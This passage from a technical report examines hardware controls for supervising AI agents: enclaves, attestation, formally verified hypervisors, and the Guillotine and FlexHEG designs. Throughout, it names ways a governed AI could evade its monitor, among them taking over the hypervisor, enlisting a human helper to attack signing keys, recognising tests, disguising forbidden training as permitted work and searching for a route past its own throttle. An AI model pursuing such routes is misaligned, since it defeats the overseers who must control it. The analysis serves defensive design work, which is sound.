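AMD has responded differently to different physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to issue mitigations for a report that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of protected virtual machines. Asad and colleagues note, however, that AMD's current firmware checks for a related memory fault when the machine starts. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access, on AMD's security processor. AMD also considered this attack out of scope but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

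Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. AMD can reply that its 2020 white paper already excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine. Intel's position is less clear-cut, because its TDX white paper claims some added defence against active attacks on the memory connection, though not against the replay of old data. Intel's more cautious 2026 paper claims full protection of memory against software, but only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, and partial or no integrity protection depending on the configuration.

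This dispute hardly matters for an AI that has only software access. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor, but relies on the same company not to tamper physically with its running machines. That assumption is awkward for a company but fits such an AI quite well, since the AI might take over the hypervisor but cannot open the server.

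The assumption fails once the AI has a human helper on site. Bypassing the throttle circuits might require work on many boards, but a monitor's signing key may be in a single server. If all 64 accelerators accept that key, one successful physical attack would unlock them all. Giving each group of accelerators its own key would limit how many one attack could unlock. Locks, cameras and a second person in the room would make the attack harder to carry out unnoticed.

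An owner or a state can tamper with its own machines unsupervised for as long as it likes, and the vendors do not claim that enclaves can withstand such attacks. A throttle that has to restrain the owner therefore needs an enclosure that protects the processor and its memory from physical tampering.

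## Attestation: proving which software is running

An enclave protects a monitor only if the monitor is running inside it. The accelerators in the running example cannot determine this from the messages they receive, because an ordinary program, or a copy of the monitor with its alarm removed, could send messages in the same format. The processor's signed attestation report lets a remote party check which software is running in the enclave before relying on it.

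*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the example, the attester is the virtual machine that holds the monitor, the verifier could be a server at the regulator, and the relying party is the throttle on each accelerator or whoever signs the accelerator's licences.

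### From the first hash to the signed report

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different number. In measured boot, each stage of a computer's start-up hashes the next stage before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can hash applications. No stage can reliably hash itself, because an altered stage could report the hash of the original, so the chain has to begin with code that is hard to change.

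The hardware collects the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If R is the register's value and m is a new measurement, the update is

new R = hash(R followed by m).

The register's final value depends on every stage and on their order. If someone replaces the kernel, the bootloader records the replacement's hash before running it. The new kernel cannot then restore the register to the expected value without breaking the hash function. Measured boot records an unsigned kernel and starts it anyway, whereas secure boot would refuse to start it.

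A confidential virtual machine starts with a measurement of its initial memory. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a working system that builds on this to run AI models on WhatsApp messages in enclaves, so that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot read the messages. AMD's security processor first hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system checks the main file system against an expected hash that it holds, and software in the main file system then checks each application. The virtual machine also obtains a signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if the report doesn't match.

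To check such a machine, the verifier sends it a nonce. The security processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The signing key is specific to the chip. AMD's processors derive it from a secret in the chip combined with the version numbers of the firmware, so a new firmware version means a new key and a new certificate. The main checks in Meta's system are these:

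| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature leads through a chain of certificates to the chipmaker's root key | A report that did not come from a genuine chip |
| The firmware is recent enough | Old firmware with known flaws |
| The measurements match approved values that nobody has withdrawn | Altered or outdated software |
| The nonce is the one the verifier sent | An old report |
| The public key belongs to the current connection | A genuine report from some other machine |

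The first check is only as good as the chipmaker's control of its root key.

### Releasing a key or a licence

A report alone can't stop an AI, so a throttle must withhold something until a valid report arrives, such as the key that decrypts the AI's weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to it, only to devices that pass attestation. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the owner of an add-on to a language model sends a random 32-byte challenge and releases a 256-bit key only if the signature is valid, the report belongs to the current session, and the owner has approved both the platform and the application. *EigenAI* (2026) divides a key among several holders, each of which checks the enclave before sending its share, so no holder can decrypt anything alone.

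The company in the example could keep its agent's weights encrypted and release the key only to a virtual machine whose measurements include the monitor. The agent would never start without the monitor. But the company can't take the key back after releasing it, so if the monitor fails an hour later, the weights are already in memory and the agent can keep running.

A licence suits a throttle better because it expires, and the authoriser would require a new report before each renewal. *RFC 9334* describes a similar arrangement, in which a watchdog timer in protected hardware forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of the machine's health. The timer is meant to defeat malware that prevents a device from rebooting and installing updates. An AI that resists being stopped would pose much the same problem.

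The verifier can interpret the report for the throttle and sign its conclusion, so the accelerator needs only a circuit that checks one signature. Birkholz and colleagues also specify that a relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until a valid result arrives, so the scheme fails closed. It does add another signing key to protect.

### Changes after launch

A fresh nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. If the hardware measured the monitor's virtual machine only at launch, a verifier that challenges it every ten minutes will receive the same correct measurement each time, even if the agent took over the monitor's operating system an hour ago. Even an up-to-date measurement can become outdated immediately after the report if the machine's state changes.

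One remedy is to measure the software again while it runs. *PDRIMA* (2025) does this at set intervals in enclaves on Arm processors, but it hashes only the parts of a program that should never change. In a compliance monitor, that would cover the instructions but not the running total of the agent's computing use.

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses the privilege levels of AMD's confidential virtual machines to check program files before they run. Before the operating system makes a file executable, a component at privilege level 0 hashes the file and looks for the hash on a signed list. The component logs each decision and extends a register with the hash of each log entry. A verifier who receives the log and a signed copy of the register's value can recompute the value from the log and detect any missing or altered entry.

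With the check, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long to start, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.2 times as long. This delay would matter little for a monitor that starts once and then runs for days. The larger limitation is that the level 0 component relies on the operating system to report every attempt to run a file, so the guarantee holds only if that part of the operating system still works correctly.

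A list of approved hashes suits the monitor's own virtual machine, which runs the same few programs every day, but not the agent's, because the agent's job is to write new programs and nobody can approve their hashes in advance.

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) considers an application that turns hostile after launch, a situation close to that of a governed AI. The design keeps the measuring code and its records in a protected part of the application's memory. The argument that the measurements stay accurate relies on a check at launch that the loaded application is the expected one, with its calls to the measuring code intact.

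### Settings outside the measurement

The hardware measures only what the designers chose to include. If the monitor reads its computing limit from a settings file that loads after the measurement, anyone able to edit the file could set the limit so high that the monitor never raised an alarm, and every report would still be valid.

Meta's system had gaps of this kind before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes four problems the security company found in the system and Meta's fixes.

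| Gap | Who could have exploited it | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Some settings loaded after the measurement | A malicious insider at Meta | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement left out the host's description of the hardware | Someone in control of the hypervisor | A bootloader that verifies the description |
| The check relied on the firmware's own statement of its version | Someone who had compromised old firmware | Reading the version from AMD's signed certificate |
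| Reports contained no nonce from the user's device | Someone who had compromised an enclave once | A nonce from the device in every report |

In each case, an attestation report could pass every check even though the guarantee behind it had failed. Exploiting the four problems did not require breaking a hash function or forging AMD's signature. Trail of Bits attributes them to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to a fundamental flaw in enclaves, and expects other systems to have the same problems.

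The full audit took 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all of low or informational severity. According to Heise's *Writing Help*, a second security company, NCC Group, separately reported 21 vulnerabilities. If a well-funded company with privacy as its main selling point had this many flaws in its system, a regulator should expect some in the first version of a compliance monitor and should pay for an audit before relying on the monitor's reports.

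### Approved software can be wrong

If the measurement is complete and nothing has changed since launch, the verifier knows exactly which monitor is running, but not whether that monitor detects forbidden training. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. Attestation can show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the application as submitted, but if the rules are biased, it shows only that the agency applied them consistently.

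*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links a running model to its results on a safety test. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs a report that links the hashes of the original and compressed versions. For the audit, the model's developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to an enclave, so neither sees the other's. The enclave runs the test and publishes a report that links the model, the test and the score. Later, when someone uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the published one and signs a report that links each answer to that model and score.

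Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
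| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%. It doubled the cost mainly because it needed a larger machine. By the paper's own figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the four ordinary cores. Most of the cost difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from running a language model without a GPU, and GPUs with confidential modes have since removed much of it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential inference can run almost as fast as ordinary inference after changes to software and configuration.

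An attested audit prevents a company from testing one model and deploying another. The model could still recognise the test and behave well until it is over, in which case the score would be misleading even though the report recorded it accurately.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that is closer to a compliance monitor, because it attests to a control that operates while the agent works. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs, and sometimes which tools it uses. Users of an online agent cannot see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. In the prototype, the enclave measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent into that program. Each answer comes with a signed report that includes the program's measurement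 and a hash of the user's request and the answer.

The prototype also used Nitro Enclaves, with agents built using the open-source software OpenClaw. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification detected every change. Four kinds of task took between 25% and 38% longer than they did outside an enclave. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, because the guardrail and everything it needs had to fit in the enclave's memory.

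The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3, the content-safety guardrail, detected only 54% of unsafe examples, so a valid proof could accompany many of the other 46%. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find ways to deceive it, as a capable agent presumably could.

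Jin and colleagues' other warning matters more for a throttle. The enclave does not measure the agent, so a flaw in the measured program might let the agent bypass the guardrail, for example if it could run commands inside the enclave. They suggest admitting only agents made up of written instructions, with no executable code. The maintenance agent has to write and run programs, so its operator would need to run those programs elsewhere or put a hardware barrier between them and the monitor.

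### Computing outside the report

Gloria Z divides the regulator's task into three parts: checking that a company's declarations about its computing are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation helps with the first two but not with completeness, because a valid report covers only one virtual machine.

In her example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it reaches the proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days (the essay rounds this to 100). This assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, reaching the limit would take 289 days.

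By the same arithmetic, an inspector has to account for all but about 0.3% of this data centre's capacity to be sure that hidden work there stays below 10²⁴ operations over a year. In a data centre ten times as large, the margin shrinks to 0.03%. The 64 accelerators in the running example would need about 181 days to reach the limit even if all of them worked on nothing else, so this accounting matters most for large sites.

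Counting the GPUs that appear in valid reports is only a partial check, because a GPU assigned to the monitored virtual machine could be working for another virtual machine minutes later. The count also misses any GPU that the inspector does not know about. For known chips, licences from an attested monitor prevent unmonitored work more directly, provided that the monitor signs them only for work it can observe.

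Without such licences, an inspector can test the declarations. Gloria Z suggests repeating a random selection of the declared jobs to see whether they needed as much computing as the company claimed. If 1% of the declarations are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a company could overstate every job by 1%, and detecting this would require each check to measure computing to within less than 1%. In another test, the inspector requests an immediate calculation with a model's weights, which a GPU can return in time only if the weights are already in its memory. Independent measurements of power use and network traffic could support both tests.

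### Small images, reproducible builds and public logs

The less software a virtual machine contains, the less there is to measure and to get wrong. Meta's basic image includes little more than the Linux kernel, the program that requests reports, a controlled channel for network traffic and some tools for collecting performance data. Gloria Z recommends leaving out remote login, command shells and package managers, because they allow changes to the machine after launch. Leaving software out brings the monitor closer to Anderson's requirement that it be small, although the Linux kernel alone is far too large to test completely.

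A verifier also has to know what software an approved hash stands for. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program and therefore the same hash. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that verifiers who do not want to trust a cloud provider blindly must be able to rebuild the whole chain of measurements, which calls for open formats and preferably open-source firmware. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained a challenge.

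Publishing the monitor's code would let the governed AI study it too. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a way to keep software private without requiring the verifier to trust its developer. One enclave compiles the source code and another tests it for faults, and each signs a report containing the hash of the source code. The verifier can match the two reports to connect the running program to the test results without seeing the program. The programs that compile and test the code must be open to inspection. A developer could still run many tests and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that the relying party prescribe the tests in advance. So far the prototype has only run a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts, and testing a compliance monitor would require much more.

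A regulator could also publish the monitor's code, keep only its thresholds secret, and include a hash of them in the measurement. Imamura notes that a hash hides data only if the data is hard to guess. A file containing a single round number would be easy to guess, so it would also need some random data.

Repeated challenges limit how long a report can stay out of date. A monitor that must renew its licences every ten minutes produces 144 reports a day, which takes only about 14 seconds in total at the speed Jin and colleagues measured. Unlike sending a new nonce, restarting the virtual machine makes the hardware measure it again and erases any change that existed only in memory. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly and lets approval of each base image expire after some weeks.

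Withdrawing approval early is slower than renewing a licence. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. The machine being checked supplies the list along with its report, so a host could keep a faulty version in use for up to a day by withholding newer lists. A throttle's verifier should therefore get the list directly from its publisher.

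Public logs make it harder to secretly substitute a modified version of the monitor. Meta submits the hash of each release to a log maintained by the internet company Cloudflare, and users' devices connect only to software whose hash is in the log. The log cannot stop Meta from releasing bad software, but it gives researchers a public record to investigate. The protection depends on trusting Cloudflare, because the log lacks the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders prove that nobody had removed an entry.

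Someone also has to decide which hashes count as approved. Bicakci would have the agency sign its list of approved software when it adopts a policy and publish it in a log, so that the agency could not secretly change it later. But an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest, and Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian such as a regulator or a standards body. Likewise, for the maintenance agent, neither the company nor any system the agent can administer should be able to add a hash to the list.

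## Running the monitor on separate hardware

A monitor can pass every attestation check and still share a processor with the AI it supervises. Programs on the same processor can leak information to each other through its caches and circuits, and giving the monitor its own hardware removes those shared parts. One published design, Guillotine, gives the supervising software its own cores inside the machine that runs the AI. Another, FlexHEG, adds a small guarantee processor beside the accelerator or on its data path.

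### What programs on one processor share

Intel, AMD and Arm build their enclaves as a special mode of an ordinary processor, so the same core runs code inside and outside the enclave. In *TeeM3*, Asmussen, Haas and colleagues (2026) blame this design for a long series of enclave leaks. In Intel's SGX, such leaks have exposed even the keys that sign attestation reports.

The TeeM3 system gives each protected program its own core. The chip is divided into tiles, each of which holds a core, an accelerator or memory. A small circuit at the edge of each tile controls everything that enters or leaves, and tiles can communicate only through channels that the operating system's kernel creates. A protected program can then lock its tile, after which the kernel cannot read the program's memory and needs the program's permission to change its channels.

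Flaws such as Spectre work through circuits inside a core, so a program on one tile cannot use them against a program on another. The tiles still share the chip's internal network and main memory. Asmussen and colleagues leave side channels through the network, memory and power use to other defences. A monitor on a separate chip with its own memory would share even less hardware.

Asmussen and colleagues tested TeeM3 on a reprogrammable chip with eight processor tiles running at up to 100 MHz. In the worst case, the extra checks slowed access to main memory by less than 1.5% and access to fast on-chip memory by up to 20%. A database ran as fast as it did without protection. TeeM3 is intended for small computers, such as those in industrial robots, so these results are only weak evidence of how much it would slow servers full of AI accelerators.

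TeeM3's kernel can still kill a protected program and reset its tile, because otherwise a misbehaving program could hold on to the hardware. An agent that took over the kernel could therefore stop a monitor running on a separate tile. The throttle still has to fail closed, as it does with an enclave.

*Airlock* (2026) only partly separates the monitor from the AI agent, because it enforces its rules from a second confidential virtual machine that can still share a processor with the agent's virtual machine.

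### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a machine for confining an AI that may be trying to escape. The attacker in its threat model is the trained model itself. The main goal is to keep the model from studying the system that confines it, because that knowledge would help it escape.

Guillotine's machine has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the AI's code, and hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. Each kind has its own caches and memory. An ordinary hypervisor relies on address tables to keep a virtual machine out of its memory, and a mistake in those tables can let the virtual machine in. Guillotine doesn't need the tables to protect the hypervisor's memory, because no wire leads there from a model core.

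Control runs only from the hypervisor core to the model core. The hypervisor core can pause the model core, read and change its memory while it is halted, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also erase leftover traces in the model core's circuits, where a model might hide information for later use. It can stop the model core from creating new machine code, which makes it harder for a model to rewrite itself. The maintenance agent's job is to write and run programs, so under this restriction its operator would probably have to run them on another machine.

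The AI reaches the outside world only through ports, which are channels that the hypervisor grants for particular devices. To fetch a file, for example, the model core writes a request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor cores, then signals one of them. The hypervisor core reads the request and checks whether it is reasonable. If so, it fetches the file and puts the result in the shared memory. A limit on the number of signals keeps the AI from overloading the hypervisor.

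GPUs are also behind ports, even though they do most of a model's arithmetic. Every job the agent sends to a GPU therefore passes through the hypervisor, which comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Servers normally avoid this extra step by giving virtual machines direct access to devices. Guillotine forbids direct access, and nobody has measured how much this would slow the system down.

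The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It can use its ports under the normal rules | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Relax the level |
| Severed | It loses all ports, but its cores stay on for examination | Relax the level |
| Offline | All cores lose power and the cables disconnect | Reconnect and restart |
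| Decapitation | The system physically damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the installation | Impossible |

The hypervisor can tighten the level on its own, but only a vote of the human administrators can relax it.

When the verdict is uncertain, severing the ports is sometimes better than slowing the chip. It blocks even the few commands a slowed agent could still send, and the model's memory stays available as evidence while the official investigates. It also cuts the agent off from its GPUs, so it would interrupt a forbidden training run. An honest user would lose about as much work as in a complete stop, but would keep the data in memory.

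Guillotine fails closed. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console regularly exchange messages called heartbeats, and the machine goes offline if either side misses one or if the hypervisor detects an error in its own operation. Going offline switches off even the hypervisor cores and physically disconnects the machine, which is a severe response when the cause may be a loose cable. Given how often Meta's training of Llama 3 broke down, an operator would need a rule that tolerates more faults for a large cluster.

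A Guillotine machine identifies itself to every computer it contacts, as a warning that it may be running a dangerous AI. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to keep models from improving one another. Taken literally, this second rule would prevent a single model from running across several machines, as the largest models often do.

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop as a design, with no built system or measurements. It needs processors that nobody makes. *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, a note from the hypervisor company Edera, calls the containment methods extreme but credits the paper with raising important questions. The criticism applies more to flooding data centres than to separating cores, which would be just as useful without the last two levels.

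### Proving the supervisor correct

Mickens and colleagues also want a formal proof that the hypervisor software is correct. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program should do, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code does this for every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, so a proof comes closer to Anderson's demand for a monitor that people can analyse completely.

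The usual model is seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and that it keeps complex functions such as memory management outside the kernel, where the proof does not cover them. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) puts the proof at roughly 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of code.

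AI has made this kind of work much faster since 2025, when Mickens and colleagues called it notoriously labour-intensive. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped verify all of xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that its developers had not designed for verification. The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long. The compiled kernel has 8,725 instructions, far fewer than the 200,000–300,000 in the Honeywell system that Anderson thought too large to analyse.

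A verified supervisor is already in commercial use. Amazon's cloud division put the hypervisor code that isolates virtual machines from one another into a separate component and proved properties of that component alone. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that every access to a virtual machine's memory, registers or devices must go through this component. The proofs establish that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. InfoQ (2026) describes it as the first formally verified isolation in a major public cloud.

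The proof does not yet cover everything a throttle would need. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the engine, list PCI device management among the functions still to be verified. Accelerators usually connect to a server as PCI devices, so the unverified part includes code that would decide which virtual machine can use which accelerator.

All of these proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described. The xv6 proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor and its devices. If that model leaves out a cache that leaks, the secret can still get out even though the proof is valid. Guillotine's separate cores address this problem directly, but proof is still useful for dealing with the programming errors they would leave in place.

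A correct supervisor can be useful without running on separate hardware. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment, and the verified kernel enforces which of them can communicate. In a standard set of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel blocked most attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. But this system controls access to tools and data, so it would not by itself detect that an agent was using its permitted accelerators for training.

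### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG's guarantee processor collects readings from an accelerator, checks them against rules, and can sign a certificate of compliance without revealing what the accelerator computed. Petrie and Aarne want a separate processor because it can be simpler than the accelerator. Its designers could publish the whole design for inspection, which chipmakers would be unlikely to do for their main products.

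A buyer would still need evidence that the manufactured chip matches the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips, or installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the harder case of an untrusted chip designer. One check would be to rerun the software that turned the design into a layout, but this software can give different results each time. Designing a modern chip can also occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small guarantee processor should be much easier to check than a whole accelerator.

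What the guarantee processor can see and block depends on where it sits.

| Position | What it can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card or management module beside the accelerator | Power use, and the accelerator's memory if the chip allows direct reads | No data, although a management module can usually switch off the server |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Traffic between servers |
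| Interlock on the accelerator's only data path | All data and instructions going in and out | Any of that data |
| Inside the accelerator chip | Potentially the chip's whole state | Potentially the whole chip |

A processor beside the accelerator is the easiest to add, but it depends on other components for its readings, so an attacker has more opportunities to falsify them. It may also be unable to read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked third-party devices from doing so in 2025.

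An interlock is a guarantee processor, or a component it controls, that all data to or from the accelerator must pass through. It can treat the accelerator as a black box because it doesn't rely on the chip to report what it received or sent. Monitoring this data also shows how accelerators work together. A single chip in a training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and the larger job is visible only in the results that many chips exchange.

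The interlock can control which chips work together by encrypting their traffic. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor sends an outside authority a request to approve its partners and supply their public keys. It then creates a random key for its own outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved partners.

If the maintenance agent needs eight accelerators to run, the regulator could approve the company's 64 accelerators as eight separate groups. A training run across all 64 would fail because chips in one group could not decrypt data from another. The agent could still train a model on eight chips, so the grouping limits the scale of a violation without preventing it.

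### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of this encryption for an H100. They allow about 50 simple operations to encrypt a byte and another 25 to authenticate it. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries up to 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting all of it takes

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

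of the chip's computing power. The same calculation gives about 11% for the accelerator's main memory, which carries 3,000 billion bytes a second. It gives 0.5% for PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server. (The paper's formula for PCIe repeats the memory's speed, but its result matches the correct speed of 128 billion bytes a second.)

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100's operation count is for matrix arithmetic, which is not the kind of work encryption needs. Dedicated encryption circuits, which network cards already contain, could do the job more efficiently. The interlock's position still matters, because by this estimate encrypting everything between the chip and its memory would take more than three times as much computation as encrypting the links between chips.

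It takes less computation to authenticate only some of the data, chosen at random so that an attacker cannot predict which. If the receiver checks one block in a thousand, someone who alters 3,000 blocks has only a 5% chance of escaping detection. This protects well against long-running interference with training traffic, but poorly against an agent that needs to alter only a single message, which would succeed 99.9% of the time. The traffic would also no longer be secret.

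### New chips, network cards and firmware

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator lets it monitor the chip most closely and makes its signals hardest to alter, but it also takes longest. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding it to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. They cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began in December 2026, chips without the processor would, on these estimates, stop being useful for that work some time between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

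Old, unprotected chips would still exist at that point. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's installed computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. If manufacturers stopped making unprotected chips as soon as protected ones appeared, and nobody retired the old ones, the old chips would still make up about 10% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. That might be too little for a competitive training run, but it would be more than enough for an AI to run a copy of itself.

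Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card the most promising option for outside developers. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some Nvidia systems, which shows that another manufacturer can supply the part. Traffic between servers passes through the card, and many cards have their own processors and encryption circuits. However, cloud companies would have to give up or adapt their existing network controls, and an attacker could separate an added card from the accelerator more easily than a circuit built into it.

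Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, and the network cards handle only traffic that leaves through the data-centre network. If the company's 64 accelerators in the running example were all in one such rack, the agent could train on them without sending the results they exchange through a network card. The guarantee processor would need to read the accelerators' memory or also control the NVLink switches.

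Firmware is the third way to install a guarantee processor. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors each, and the one that communicates with the host has access to the whole GPU. New firmware could turn such a processor into a guarantee processor on chips already in use. But only the manufacturer can sign that firmware, and outsiders would struggle to verify what it does on a proprietary chip.

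Petrie and Aarne think a firmware or retrofitted version could be ready within two to four years of their April 2025 report, between spring 2027 and spring 2029, if integration proves straightforward. However, they wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction. The prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside and does not sit on the data path, so it demonstrates part of the monitoring but not the interlock.

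### How the two designs compare

| | Guillotine | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The AI, including one that deceives technicians | Companies and states that own the chips, and thieves |
| Trusted computing base | Special processor cores, hypervisor, kill switches and detector, and to some extent the administrators | Guarantee processor, its rules and the enclosure, plus the accelerator if its own counters supply evidence |
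| Cost | No estimate | Development of $10–100 million, then ideally 1–2% of data-centre cost, or 5% if regulation requires it |
| Readiness | Design only | Design and a power-measuring prototype |

Guillotine offers little protection against an owner who wants the AI to run freely, since the owner's staff operate the console. Mickens and colleagues rely on laws and inspections to deal with such owners. Petrie and Aarne's analysis of FlexHEG instead considers companies, states and thieves as attackers, but not an AI running on the accelerator.

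The interlock should still work against such an AI, because it is designed to treat the accelerator and its output as untrusted. An AI with only software access would have to find a flaw in the guarantee processor's software, which interprets that output. Guillotine's hypervisor is exposed in the same way, because it reads requests that the AI has written. Formal verification would reduce this risk in both designs, and Guillotine includes it.

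Both designs start from a small trusted core and then add something large to it. Guillotine's hypervisor may be small enough to verify, but it acts on the output of a misbehaviour detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box inside the trusted computing base. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that is simple but fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100. They also suggest that a language model could examine the usage logs. A neural network used to detect misbehaviour or examine logs would again fail Anderson's requirement of small size.

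*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a secure weight module, a device that would shrink the trusted computing base much further. It would store a model's weights and do all of the model's computing inside a sealed boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface. This would make it much harder for an agent to copy its own weights. The module is still a proposal. Its main purpose is to prevent theft, so a throttle would also need a way to judge what the model was doing.

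By FlexHEG's figures, encrypting NVLink adds about 3% overhead, which is within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable under regulation. Encrypting memory adds 11%, which exceeds that limit unless dedicated circuits reduce it. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that governments reduce the legal liability of companies that use it.

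### Evidence that the AI produces

Separate hardware protects the monitor's code and keys, but the monitor's evidence still comes from the governed system. Guillotine's detector examines the AI's memory, requests and answers, all of which the AI helped to produce. FlexHEG's interlock can verify that data came from a particular accelerator, but this doesn't verify that the data means what the operator or the agent claims.

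Petrie and Aarne propose checking such claims by recomputing. The operator, or software on the host, declares each calculation before the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample and compares the results. This would quickly expose widespread falsification but would probably miss a single false result. The check also depends on genuine inputs, and reads of the accelerator's memory may pass through several other components. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to deceive the guarantee processor with false reads if the network traffic were genuine. For an AI with only software access, that depends on whether it can reach any software involved in the reads.

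An agent that disguises forbidden training as ordinary work doesn't need to falsify any readings, and Petrie and Aarne leave that problem to future research.

Some violations may be undetectable by any monitor at the chip because they involve the same computation as permitted work. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, where the guarantee processor cannot determine whether the recipient of the results will repair the flaws or exploit them. The maintenance agent might run that search every night as part of its job, and it could use the same computation to look for a way past its own throttle.

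## Sealing the hardware against physical tampering

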